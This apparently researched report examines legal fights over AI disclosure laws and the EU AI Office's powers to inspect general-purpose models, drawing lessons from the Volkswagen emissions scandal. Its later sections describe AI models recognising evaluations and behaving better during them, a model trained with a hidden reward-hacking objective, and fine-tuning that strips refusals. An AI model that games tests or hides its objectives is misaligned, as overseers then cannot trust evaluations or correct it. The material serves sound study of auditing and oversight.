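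The ruling helps California less on trade secrets. A lower court had found that Oregon would have to pay drug companies if it published their trade secrets, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. According to the court's summary, reproduced in PhRMA's petition to the Supreme Court (PhRMA, 2026), none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the companies' claim. But the companies can mark information as a trade secret, and Oregon may then publish it only if the public interest requires it. Oregon had never published any marked information by the time of the ruling. AB 2013 has no such procedure, as xAI emphasized in its motion.

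Three Ninth Circuit judges heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, but *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the panel appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. However, Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

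The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November 2026. The district court has paused its own proceedings until the appeal is over, and the duty to publish remains in force.

The Supreme Court could still change the law the panel relied on. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug companies' appeal, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, cites an estimate that the court takes 70 to 75 percent of cases after such a request. One question in the petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). AI was not highly regulated when xAI began work in 2023, so a ruling for Oregon on that ground might not help California much.

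The free speech claim threatens other laws more than the property claim does. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling applying strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including the rules on AI safety documents in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards the state, but worried more about the cost of such lawsuits and about companies using injunctions to suspend laws unpredictably.

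### Can a short summary help a rival copy a model?

xAI's best argument is that competitors can learn a lot from a little. A rival that sees an unfamiliar source in xAI's summary can obtain the same data. If it learns how large the datasets are, it can compare them with its own and look for gaps. Knowing how xAI cleans its data would tell it which data the company values. In *Reilly*, too, the court worried about information that would make it "much easier to reverse engineer" the tobacco companies' products, although nobody could have copied a cigarette from that information alone.

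The argument is plausible because finding good data takes time and money, while copying someone else's choice takes little of either. A developer may therefore care about keeping even the name of a single licensed archive secret. The name would mean little to most Grok users, but a competitor could contact the archive's owner the same day.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with xAI and also have data to protect, but they published their summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary groups the data into broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also disclosed that it began collecting data around 2018. A competitor could have guessed almost all of this. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts such summaries, xAI would have to show why its own would reveal more.

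These summaries show only that a developer can publish a vague description without harm, not that it could safely publish a detailed one. California has not announced how much detail it will accept, and its lawyers have argued only that the law calls for general descriptions. If vague summaries are enough, xAI has little to lose by complying, but the public learns little. Requiring more detail would make the disclosures more useful but would also strengthen xAI's property claim.

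Secrecy about training data is also less complete than xAI assumes in its argument. Musser describes membership inference, in which an outsider, without the developer's cooperation, sends a model carefully chosen inputs and judges from its answers whether a particular text was in the training data. However, the outsider has to suspect a source before testing for it, and a published list of sources would remove that step.

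### Four ways to draft a rule that survives a lawsuit

Musser suggests four ways legislators can reduce the risk of losing this kind of case when they regulate AI. Courts have decided too few cases to support firm predictions.

He first advises legislators not to treat transparency as the solution to every problem. They can set a numerical standard or rely on ordinary liability for harm, and a rule about results does not require the company to publish its methods. But choosing the standard is difficult. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that an algorithm for predicting reoffending was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future offenders than white ones. Legislators could have responded with a numerical limit on unfairness, but they would have had to choose which measure of fairness to use, because computer scientists then proved that no algorithm can satisfy several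 intuitive measures at once if the groups' underlying rates of reoffending differ. Disclosure rules became popular partly because they let legislators avoid this choice.

Musser suggests that legislators who want disclosure make it a condition of a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model, without promising to keep the information secret. Monsanto had a claim because the statute had promised secrecy, so a company that never received such a promise would have a weaker one. Some scholars object that the government may not make a company give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence. It is unclear how American courts would apply this doctrine, called unconstitutional conditions, to a disclosure requirement.

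His third suggestion is to create a procedure for compensation, such as the arbitration in the pesticide scheme. A court would then have little reason to strike down the whole law, because a company that lost a trade secret could claim its value. This probably offers the best protection against a takings claim, but it could be expensive. An arbitrator would have to price a secret that nobody has ever sold, and leading AI companies could claim very large sums. To limit what it owes, a state might demand less information than it needs.

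Finally, Musser tells regulators to be prepared to litigate. The government does not always have to compensate owners for property it takes in an emergency, and states traditionally have more freedom when they protect public health. A duty to disclose how a developer tests a powerful model for dangerous abilities might qualify. But regulators would not know whether these arguments work until they had passed the law and defended it in court, and a judge might suspend the law in the meantime.

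These suggestions would matter little for information that only a regulator sees, because disclosing a trade secret in confidence need not destroy it. The regulator would still have to keep the information from competitors, which the EPA did not intend to do with Monsanto's data.

### Redactions in safety documents under SB 53

California avoided part of the problem in a different law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53). The law requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish information about how they test them for safety. According to Sokhansanj, developers may redact trade secrets from the published documents, and the state must leave trade secrets out of its own public reports.

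These exceptions make a takings claim much harder, because a company that is allowed to black out a secret can hardly complain that the state forced it to publish it. Hattingh also expects SB 53 to be safer in court because it concerns risks of mass death and billion-dollar damage, where the public interest is more obvious than in a list of datasets.

The drawback is that the developer makes the first decision about what counts as a secret and has a motive to define it broadly. In a safety document, a company might disclose that it tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but redact how it ran the test or how close the model came. Some of the redacted details could be real trade secrets and others merely embarrassing, but someone who sees only the redacted version cannot tell which are which.

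## The European AI Office's right to look inside general-purpose models

Under California's SB 53, the public has to trust developers to redact only real trade secrets from their safety documents. The European Union also lets companies keep most technical details from the public, but it gives officials a right to see them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has had the power to inspect the most widely used AI models, and the Commission's rules allow the office to ask for the weights.

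### What providers owe to officials, customers and the public

The AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can perform many tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. Providers of such models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that providers have longer to comply for models that were already on the market by 2 August 2025.

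Margoni and King (2026) describe how these duties require providers to give different information to different audiences. Authorities get the technical documentation, businesses that build the model into their own products get information about what it can and cannot do, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Only the duty to publish this summary resembles California's AB 2013. Providers also need a policy for complying with copyright law.

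Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, have further duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers they must address, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. They must test the model by trying to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. A developer that publishes its model's weights under an open licence can skip some of the paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk.

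### From a letter to a withdrawal order

The mildest power is to demand information by letter. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition), the Commission may demand the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state in the letter the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. For example, if a company says publicly that it tested its model for help with biological weapons, the AI Office can ask for the results.

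*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. If a model poses systemic risk, the office can also evaluate it to investigate that risk, without first showing that the documents fell short. The most likely trigger is a warning from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the office.

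Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, and an evaluator could learn little about a language model from its source code without them. The Commission addressed this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before its powers began. Its evaluators may ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. They can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. A provider might argue in court that this goes further than the Act, but "further appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase.

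The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train its next version to answer them well. How much the evaluators would learn also depends on whether the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

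The 2026 regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before finishing its case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence of a breach looks sufficient at first sight. The Commission would not have to explain why the model behaves dangerously. Such an order would work much better against a hosted model than an open-weight one, because a recall would not delete downloaded copies.

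*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps the fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading answers, ignored a requested measure or refused access to a model.

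Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts this five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as the breach that the access might reveal, so a company with something serious to hide could decide to refuse and pay the fine. The Commission could respond by restricting the model, which would probably hurt a large provider more than the fine.

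Articles 91 to 93 also give the AI Office no power to search a company's premises. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such a power in Article 75a, which lets the office inspect premises and interview people. That article applies to AI systems the office supervises directly, such as a chatbot a company has built on its own model. An inspector could therefore enter the company's premises to investigate the chatbot, but would need the company's cooperation to evaluate the model underneath.

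### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests the same week.

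The EU's questioning of companies came shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

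Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about the safety and security of models, evaluations by outsiders and how companies monitor a model after its release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives the figure of more than 30 for requests on both subjects, with recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

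The copyright requests show that some breaches are easy to detect. Officials can check whether a company has published a summary by looking at its website, without seeing trade secrets or interpreting the model's weights. Checking whether the summary is accurate would be much harder.

Under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that companies could ignore them. Mondaq explains that the AI Office does have a type of simple request that companies need not answer, but it applies to AI systems rather than models. A company that answers such a request falsely can still be fined.

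In October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing the replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, Arab 48 reported. It had not announced any finding of a breach. So far the public evidence shows only that the office can get companies to reply to its letters. It is still unknown whether a leading developer would hand over its weights or withdraw a profitable model if the Commission asked.

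### Does Article 78 let a company refuse?

Article 78, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. The article makes an exception for cases covered by the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which, as Kilic notes, permits disclosure for purposes such as whistle-blowing.

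Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this protection goes too far. He says the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and authorities will usually read it narrowly, but a company can call something a trade secret with little evidence. He expects authorities to spend their time litigating over the right to see a document while companies redact or withhold it. He also thinks the Act fails to distinguish between publishing a secret and showing it to a regulator in confidence.

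The text of the Act does not fully support Gauci. He quotes Article 78 as stating that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the article does not contain these words. It does list the effective implementation of the Act, including inspections and audits, among the interests that officials must protect when they handle confidential information. It also limits officials to asking for what is "strictly necessary", but it does not give companies a right to refuse. A company that thinks a request goes too far has to challenge it and risks a fine if it loses.

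Margoni and King also read the Act differently on public and confidential disclosure. They argue that it already restricts sensitive information to narrow audiences bound by confidentiality and makes public only what people need to hold companies to account. This seems the better reading for general-purpose models, since the documentation for authorities and the public summary are separate duties.

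Gauci's point about delay is harder to dismiss. Even a company with a weak secrecy claim can argue for months about what disclosure is necessary, and by then it may have replaced the model. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure environment. He also wants secure facilities and expert panels, and would require companies to prove that disclosure is harmful rather than regulators to prove that it is necessary.

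Under the 2026 regulation, each decision demanding access to a model must set a deadline, and outside experts must commit to secrecy and show that they can keep information secure. The Commission can also require a company to justify its claim of confidentiality for each document, and may treat a document as not confidential if the company doesn't justify the claim.

That last rule concerns what the Commission may pass on to others, not what it may see. For example, its case against one developer might rely on documents from a rival. The accused developer would get versions without the rival's secrets. A few of its outside lawyers and experts could usually read the full documents if they promised not to share them, even with their client. Competition authorities have used similar arrangements for years.

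The regulation covers only general-purpose models. National authorities, whose budgets and expertise vary, supervise most other AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications. Gauci's criticism may be more accurate for those systems.

### Who weighs the secret: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Gauci also relies on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions, but the company that ran the check refused to explain its logic, claiming that it was a trade secret.

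As Gauci reports, the court held that a trade secret does not automatically justify a refusal. An authority or court, rather than the company, has to weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation in each case. In practice, the company has to show the disputed information to the authority or court so that it can make this judgment, though the customer may still never see the formula.

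The case concerned an individual's right to information, not the AI Office's powers. Gauci finds in it a presumption in favour of transparency, which seems to stretch a ruling that calls for weighing the interests case by case. Still, the ruling makes it harder for a company to argue that it can withhold information just by calling it a trade secret, and that argument should be even weaker against a regulator that has to keep the secret.

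The court also held that a complicated algorithm does not excuse a company from giving an intelligible explanation. A company that cannot explain its black-box system might therefore have to use a simpler scoring method for credit decisions.

### What trade treaties allow regulators to demand

International law could still obstruct inspections if it forbade governments to demand trade secrets. The most widely applicable rule is Article 39 of TRIPS, which protects "undisclosed information". According to Kilic, the United States wanted the treaty to recognize trade secrets as property, but other countries did not agree. The negotiators based Article 39 on unfair competition law instead. It requires countries to let the owner of a secret act against people who obtain or use it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A regulator who checks source code in confidence hardly fits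 this description, unlike a competitor who bribes an engineer for it.

Another paragraph of the same article, 39.3, covers secrets that companies must give to governments. Many countries require companies to submit unpublished test data before they can sell a new medicine or farm chemical. Governments must protect such data against unfair commercial use. They must also keep it from the public, unless disclosure is necessary to protect people or they have ensured that competitors cannot exploit it unfairly.

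Some newer trade agreements go further and restrict demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbids a government to require access to the source code of another member's companies, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using their software. But it lets regulators and courts demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided they guard against unauthorized disclosure.

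Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, an agreement among mostly Pacific countries, contains a similar ban. It applies only to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Unlike the USMCA, it has no general exception for regulators, although a government may order a company to change its code to comply with the law. A regulator could also argue that it is investigating a suspected breach rather than setting a condition for sale.

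The European Union belongs to neither agreement, so these clauses do not limit the AI Office. The EU has accepted source-code clauses in some of its own trade agreements, including those with Japan and the United Kingdom, but with exceptions for regulators. In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for such a clause in World Trade Organization negotiations on electronic commerce, because it wanted more room to regulate large technology companies at home. This did not change the clause in the USMCA.

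A country bound by such a clause could probably still investigate a particular AI model, but it is less clear that it could demand the source code of every model before allowing its sale. The clauses also don't mention weights, and because programmers don't write weights, a government could argue that a ban on demanding source code does not cover them. A developer would presumably reply that the weights are the most valuable part of its software and deserve at least as much protection.

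### How Nevada checks the code of gambling machines

Regulators of gambling machines have long dealt with secret code. To sell a new slot machine in Nevada, a manufacturer must submit the machine and its source code to the state's Gaming Control Board, which keeps the code confidential. Engineers check that the machine's results are random and that over many games it would pay back at least 75 percent of the money players bet. Private laboratories registered with the state now do much of this testing.

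A manufacturer could submit a fair program and install a different one in the casino. To detect this, inspectors visit casinos and compare the digital fingerprint of a machine's software with that of the approved version, without having to read the code again.

Nevada also learned that inspectors can be a risk. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer who examined machines for the board, used what he knew from the job to rig slot machines for accomplices. He later wrote a program to predict the numbers in keno, a game similar to a lottery. The scheme collapsed in 1995, after an accomplice won $100,000 in Atlantic City and the casino became suspicious. A regulator that collects secrets therefore has to check on its own staff, for example by recording who opens which files and not leaving one person alone with sensitive code.

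The AI Office could use fingerprints in the same way, but evaluating a model would be much harder than evaluating a slot machine in Nevada. An engineer can read a slot machine's program and calculate the payout, and the law sets a minimum payout. No one can calculate from a model's weights whether it would help someone attack a power grid, and the AI Act does not set a numerical limit on such help.

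The office therefore needs staff who can run and modify very large models, design tests for them, and recognize when a provider has supplied a restricted version. It also needs specialists in biology and cybersecurity to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser.

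The Commission may struggle to find enough people who are both skilled and independent. Before it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. Many of the people with the most experience testing advanced models got it by working for those providers.

Evaluators would also need better security than a gambling regulator, because a thief who stole a model's weights could run the whole model without its safeguards, whereas one who stole a slot machine's code might cheat some casinos. The Commission could reduce this risk by having its evaluators work on the provider's own computers, which the 2026 regulation allows, and keeping the weights there. The evaluators would then depend on equipment the provider controls, and would have to check that the provider had not substituted a different model.

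## Testing a product that can recognise the test: Volkswagen's emissions software and AI evaluations

An evaluator can test the right model and still get the wrong result if the model behaves differently during the test. Car regulators have faced a similar problem. For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Regulators could not see the software responsible, but they eventually made the company admit what it had done.

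### How the cars passed in the laboratory

A carmaker must show that a new model meets emissions limits before selling it in the United States. A tester puts the car on a dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn, and drives it at prescribed speeds. The main American test takes 31 minutes and simulates 11 miles of city driving. Regulators publish the speeds so that any laboratory can repeat the test.

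Volkswagen's engineers used the published test speeds to cheat. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how they began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. They realized they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would want, so they programmed the engine's computer to compare the car's movements with the standard tests. The computer ran the emission controls properly when the movements matched and cut them back when they didn't, which let the car emit up to 40 times the legal amount of NOx.

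The EPA, which enforces the limits, had dealt with this kind of cheating before. In 1998 it sued the leading makers of diesel truck engines for programming their engines to meet the limits at the tested speeds and pollute more on long drives. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of NOx and that the makers agreed to pay $83 million. They argue that the EPA could have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal.

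### Three cars on the road

The research that exposed Volkswagen began as an effort to show European legislators that low NOx emissions from diesel cars were feasible, not as a search for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to test diesel cars sold in the United States for this purpose, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the research team. West Virginia University got the contract, worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

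For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that measures exhaust gases during a drive. They first checked the cars' computers for fault codes and found none. They then drove five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

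WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that two of the cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal NOx limit on the five routes, and the other 5 to 20 times. CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* identifies the third car as a BMW X5. It generally stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times the limit on the hilly route.

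The team also had both Volkswagens tested in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator. One emitted about half the legal limit and the other little more than a third. A broken catalyst would probably have raised emissions in the laboratory too. Cold engines could not explain the gap between the laboratory and road results, because the researchers had warmed up the engines before the road tests.

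The Volkswagen on the long trip emitted six times the limit on average but was under the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a team that had tested it only on a level motorway might have concluded that it was clean. Thompson and colleagues also warned that their findings applied only to the three cars they tested.

### How regulators got a confession

Carder presented the results in San Diego in the spring of 2014, and EPA staff attended. CARB and the EPA then ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, the company's employees gave them data and presentations that suggested innocent technical causes. Volkswagen also updated the software in existing cars, supposedly to fix the problem, but the update made the cheating more precise. It checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which a driver on a dynamometer has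 no reason to do.

Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating to CARB on 3 September 2015. According to the EPA's notice of violation that month, the company did so only after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it adequately explained the measurements. This threat let the regulators get an admission without having to find the cheating code themselves. An authority that licensed AI models could use the same threat, but only against developers that need its approval.

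In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, and a grand jury charged six of its executives and employees. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost at about $21 billion, or about $35,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 affected cars in the United States. The company also had to start testing its cars on the road with the kind of equipment that had revealed its cheating. It faced a recall of 11 million cars worldwide, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*.

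### May outsiders read a car's software?

Someone might have discovered the cheating sooner by reading the software, but American copyright law made this risky. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in their own cars. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had asked for exemptions for people who repair, modify or study car software. Carmakers objected that drivers would use the exemptions to evade emissions limits. The EPA opposed an exemption for repairs and modifications for a similar reason and had reservations about one for research. After the scandal broke, EFF pointed out that the law had shielded Volkswagen's code from outside investigators and that the EPA was making it harder for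 itself to discover such violations.

The Librarian granted exemptions in October 2015, but delayed those for vehicles by a year. The text in the Federal Register (2015) allows "good-faith security research", defined as work on security flaws and vulnerabilities, on lawfully acquired vehicles in a controlled environment. Code that cheats an emissions test is not obviously a security flaw or vulnerability, so a researcher looking for it could still have faced legal uncertainty.

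EFF's argument is sound, but the copyright law was only part of the problem. An engine computer contains a lot of code, so an outsider also needed a reason to suspect it and some idea of what to look for. The road tests provided the reason without requiring anyone to bypass the software's access controls.

In 2024 researchers asked for a similar exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The Librarian refused because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201 (Federal Register, 2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because the Copyright Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves break section 1201. But that clarification does not give researchers access to hosted models, which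 they can use only through accounts that the company can close, whereas a car's software comes with the car.

### The cheating code in 406 files

In their 2017 paper *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues explained how the cheating worked. They studied firmware, the software built into the engine's computer. They got it from car enthusiasts who modify their engines and from Volkswagen's official portal for repair shops. They also found leaked technical documents that described the code.

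The documents gave the cheating function a harmless name, the "acoustic condition". It measured how far the car had travelled, d, at each time t since the engine started, and checked whether the distance stayed between two curves:

d_low(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ d_high(t)

A car following a standard test stays between the curves drawn around that test, but in ordinary driving it soon leaves them. One version of the software from December 2014 had curves that matched 17 official driving patterns, including some from a test that Europe did not introduce until 2017.

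Once the researchers knew this pattern, they wrote a program to look for it. The program successfully analyzed 924 firmware files, taking less than two minutes each on average, and found the function in 406. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of these. Contag and colleagues also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code and that Volkswagen had switched it on by setting the values.

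Contag and colleagues' program did not search for timers, so it would miss a car that used one to cheat. Because emissions tests are short, a car can keep its emissions controls on for about as long as a test lasts and then reduce them. The researchers found this method by hand in the Fiat 500X.

### Europe's road tests

European regulators were planning road tests before the scandal. A study by the ICCT (2014) covered 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. Most suppliers of its European data belonged to a working group helping the European Commission add road tests to the approval process.

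Since September 2017, new types of car in the European Union have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The road test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes city, country and motorway driving, but the law does not fix the route or the speed at each moment. At first, cars on the road could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which was lenient but far below what the Volkswagens had emitted in California.

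Inspectors can also look for cheating without reading the code. The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests to find suspicious changes in emission controls. For example, an inspector might repeat the laboratory test with one condition slightly changed. If emissions rose sharply, the manufacturer would have to explain why, because such a small change should not have a large effect.

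### What evaluators can learn with different access

Evaluators can also test an AI model from the outside or look inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to a model and sees the answers, which is like measuring a car's exhaust. The evaluator can prove that the model gives dangerous advice or treats two groups of people differently, but not why. Some companies also show the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, which helps the evaluator see how close the model came to a different answer.

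White-box access includes the weights and the intermediate results the model computes while producing an answer. Evaluators can use these to search more efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. If a model refuses to answer questions about explosives, for instance, fine-tuning can remove the refusal and show what the model can explain.

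Casper and colleagues call the third kind outside-the-box access. It covers the developer's records, including training data, methods and internal test results. In the Volkswagen case, the equivalent would have been Bosch's technical documents and the minutes of engineers' meetings. Such records can show what a developer knew and what the model was rewarded for in training, which an evaluator might not be able to work out from the model itself.

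*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system. It warns that wider access can damage a company's competitive position or help people who want to exploit the system. These points are reasonable, but the paper also claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. The same claim about Volkswagen's emissions tests would have been false, because the cars' software recognised the tests and lowered emissions during them.

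A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested how much the extra access helps. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and did not find it. One experiment with four teams can't show how often the extra access would make this difference, but it supports the AI Office's decision to ask for more than black-box access.

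### Models that can tell a test from ordinary use

AI tests are often recognisable as tests. A test may be an exam question with numbered answers, or a story in which an office assistant happens to find the password to a bank account. Real users tend to write less tidy requests. A model trained on large amounts of text, including papers about AI testing, can detect the difference. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

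Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can recognise tests in 2025. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would assign the test the higher probability 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Newer models may well do better.

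This ability matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as lying about its work. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the model's written reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

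Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated set of tests, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers also found patterns of activity inside the model linked to this awareness. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

By early 2026 the problem had made at least one evaluation impractical. According to Anthropic, Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and saw no severe misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

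Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real users' requests, much as Europe made emissions tests more realistic by testing cars on the road. Dangerous abilities are harder to test realistically, because an evaluator can't let a model attack a real power grid, and a simulated grid may contain clues that it is not real.

### How much of a model can researchers read?

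If researchers could read a model's weights as Contag and colleagues read firmware, evaluation awareness would be less of a problem. They have made progress on small pieces of a model's computation. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the Texas activity was a real step in the computation.

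The method gave researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the model's computation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyze. An inspector could not use this method to find out how a model would respond to millions of different users.

The larger obstacle is that a model can learn during training to behave differently in tests even if no engineer intended it, so there may be no document describing the behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, decided to cheat, held meetings about it and used a function that Bosch had documented, which left evidence for investigators. Once Contag and colleagues had found the function in a few cars, they could search for the same pattern in hundreds of files. In AI, the numbers that produce the behaviour may be in different places in the next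 model. A developer could also deliberately train a model to cheat. The developer's records might then contain evidence, which is a good reason for inspectors to ask for them.

This difference affects what a law should prohibit. If an authority had to prove that a developer intended a model to deceive evaluators, it might often fail. The EPA's definition of a defeat device covers any device, whatever its maker intended, that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, with a few exceptions such as preventing accidents. A law on AI could require a model to be as safe in ordinary use as in tests, whatever the cause of any difference. The authority would then only have to prove that the model was less safe in ordinary use, though it would still need realistic tests to do so.

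### Why a clean test does not prove that a model is safe

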